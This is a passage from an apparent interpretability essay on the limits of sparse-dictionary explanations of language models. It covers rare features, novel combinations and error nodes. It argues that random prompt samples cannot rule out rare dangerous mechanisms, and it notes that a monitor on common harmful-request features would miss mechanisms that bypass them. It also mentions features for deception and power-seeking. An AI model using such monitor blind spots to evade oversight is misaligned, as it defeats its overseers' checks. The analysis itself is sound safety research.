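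*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) shows mathematically that even an ideal dictionary can omit a feature that varies widely while all the dictionary's own features are inactive. But if a missing feature is active only when another feature is, as "labrador" is active only when "dog" is, the dictionary has to incorporate the labrador direction into its dog feature. The rare concept then does not appear in an error node, and a reader who sees the label "dog" would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

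The paper also found structure that real dictionaries had missed. In dictionaries trained on code, the clearest departures from the theory involved features that respond to white space, which suggests that representing more of the formatting would have been useful.

### What reuse can help with

What remains unexplained after many prompts falls into three categories: rare features, new combinations of common features, and computation that no feature represents.

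Reuse can help with rare features, but slowly. A team that explains 10,000 random prompts is unlikely to reuse a label for a feature that appears in one prompt in a million. But rarity depends on the mix of prompts, so a team that works only on the subject where the feature occurs may use the same label every day. Sharing labels also helps, since a feature that one team sees once may appear often across a thousand teams. If the dictionary doesn't contain the feature, someone has to train a larger one before anyone can label it.

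New combinations of familiar features don't show up on the accumulation curve. The National Digital Analytics Group is a made-up organisation, so the model that completed its acronym had probably never seen it, but the features for the first letters of "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" could all be familiar from other prompts. A team would then have no new features to label, but would still have to work out how the familiar ones produce "DAG". With 100,000 labelled features, about 5 billion pairs are possible, so a team can't list the combinations in advance even if its list of features is complete.

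Labels make a new combination easier to explain, but a rule for how the parts combine helps most. The addition circuit has such a rule, but researchers understand few other global circuits this well. Neurons and features seldom recur across prompts for the same task, which suggests that new combinations are common even within a single task.

Earlier explanations are of almost no use for computation that the dictionary has no features for. An error node lumps together everything the dictionary missed at one layer and position, so a team can't match error nodes across graphs. At most, the team can reuse its knowledge of where its dictionary fails. Large and small dictionaries do poorly on the same tokens, so the team could use a small dictionary's errors to predict that a prompt will be hard to explain before anyone spends two hours on its graph.

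It can be hard to tell which category a gap belongs to. Sonnet might represent one of the missing boroughs with a feature too rare for the dictionary to learn, with several broader features together, or in a form that a sparse dictionary can't capture. Training a larger dictionary would resolve this only if a borough feature appeared, because its continued absence would be compatible with all three possibilities.

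### Whether rare computation matters

For many purposes, a team can ignore rare computation. A feature that affects one token in a billion has almost no effect on the model's average behaviour, and a developer who wants to know why a model gives poor medical advice can study typical medical questions. An explanation that covers 84% of feature use may be enough to find the fault. The case for ignoring rare features is weaker when they are considered as a group. In the 1/rank example, each feature outside the most common 10% is negligible, but together they account for 16% of use.

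Explaining typical prompts provides little support for a claim about everything a model can do, such as "This model will never help with an attack." That claim is false if even one prompt can make the model help, however rare that prompt is in ordinary use. If a team examines 10,000 randomly chosen prompts and finds no sign of a dangerous mechanism, it can rule out, with 95% confidence, only mechanisms that operate on more than about 3 prompts in 10,000. In a model that answers a billion prompts a day, a mechanism just below that rate could operate almost 300,000 times a day. A random sample also doesn't represent the prompts of attackers, who choose theirs deliberately.

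Searching the dictionary for dangerous features would avoid the need to find the right prompt, but an empty result is weak evidence that the model has none. Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, yet the search found no features for about 40% of them. Finding a dangerous feature doesn't show that the model will behave dangerously, either. Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception and power-seeking, but warned that knowing about lies, being able to lie, and actually lying are different things.

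Safety researchers might not need to find every rare trigger. Even if an unusual phrase sets off a harmful behaviour, the model still has to write the malware or the lie, and it may use common features for code or persuasion. In Haiku, features for many specific kinds of harm feed into the same general features for harmful requests. If dangerous computation usually passes through a few common features like these, monitoring them could catch cases that nobody had traced. The scrambled request somewhat supports this idea, because the refusal features were active even though nobody could see what had activated them. But the monitor would miss a mechanism that bypassed the common features or worked through the error nodes, and researchers would need a fuller account of the rare cases to know how often that happens.
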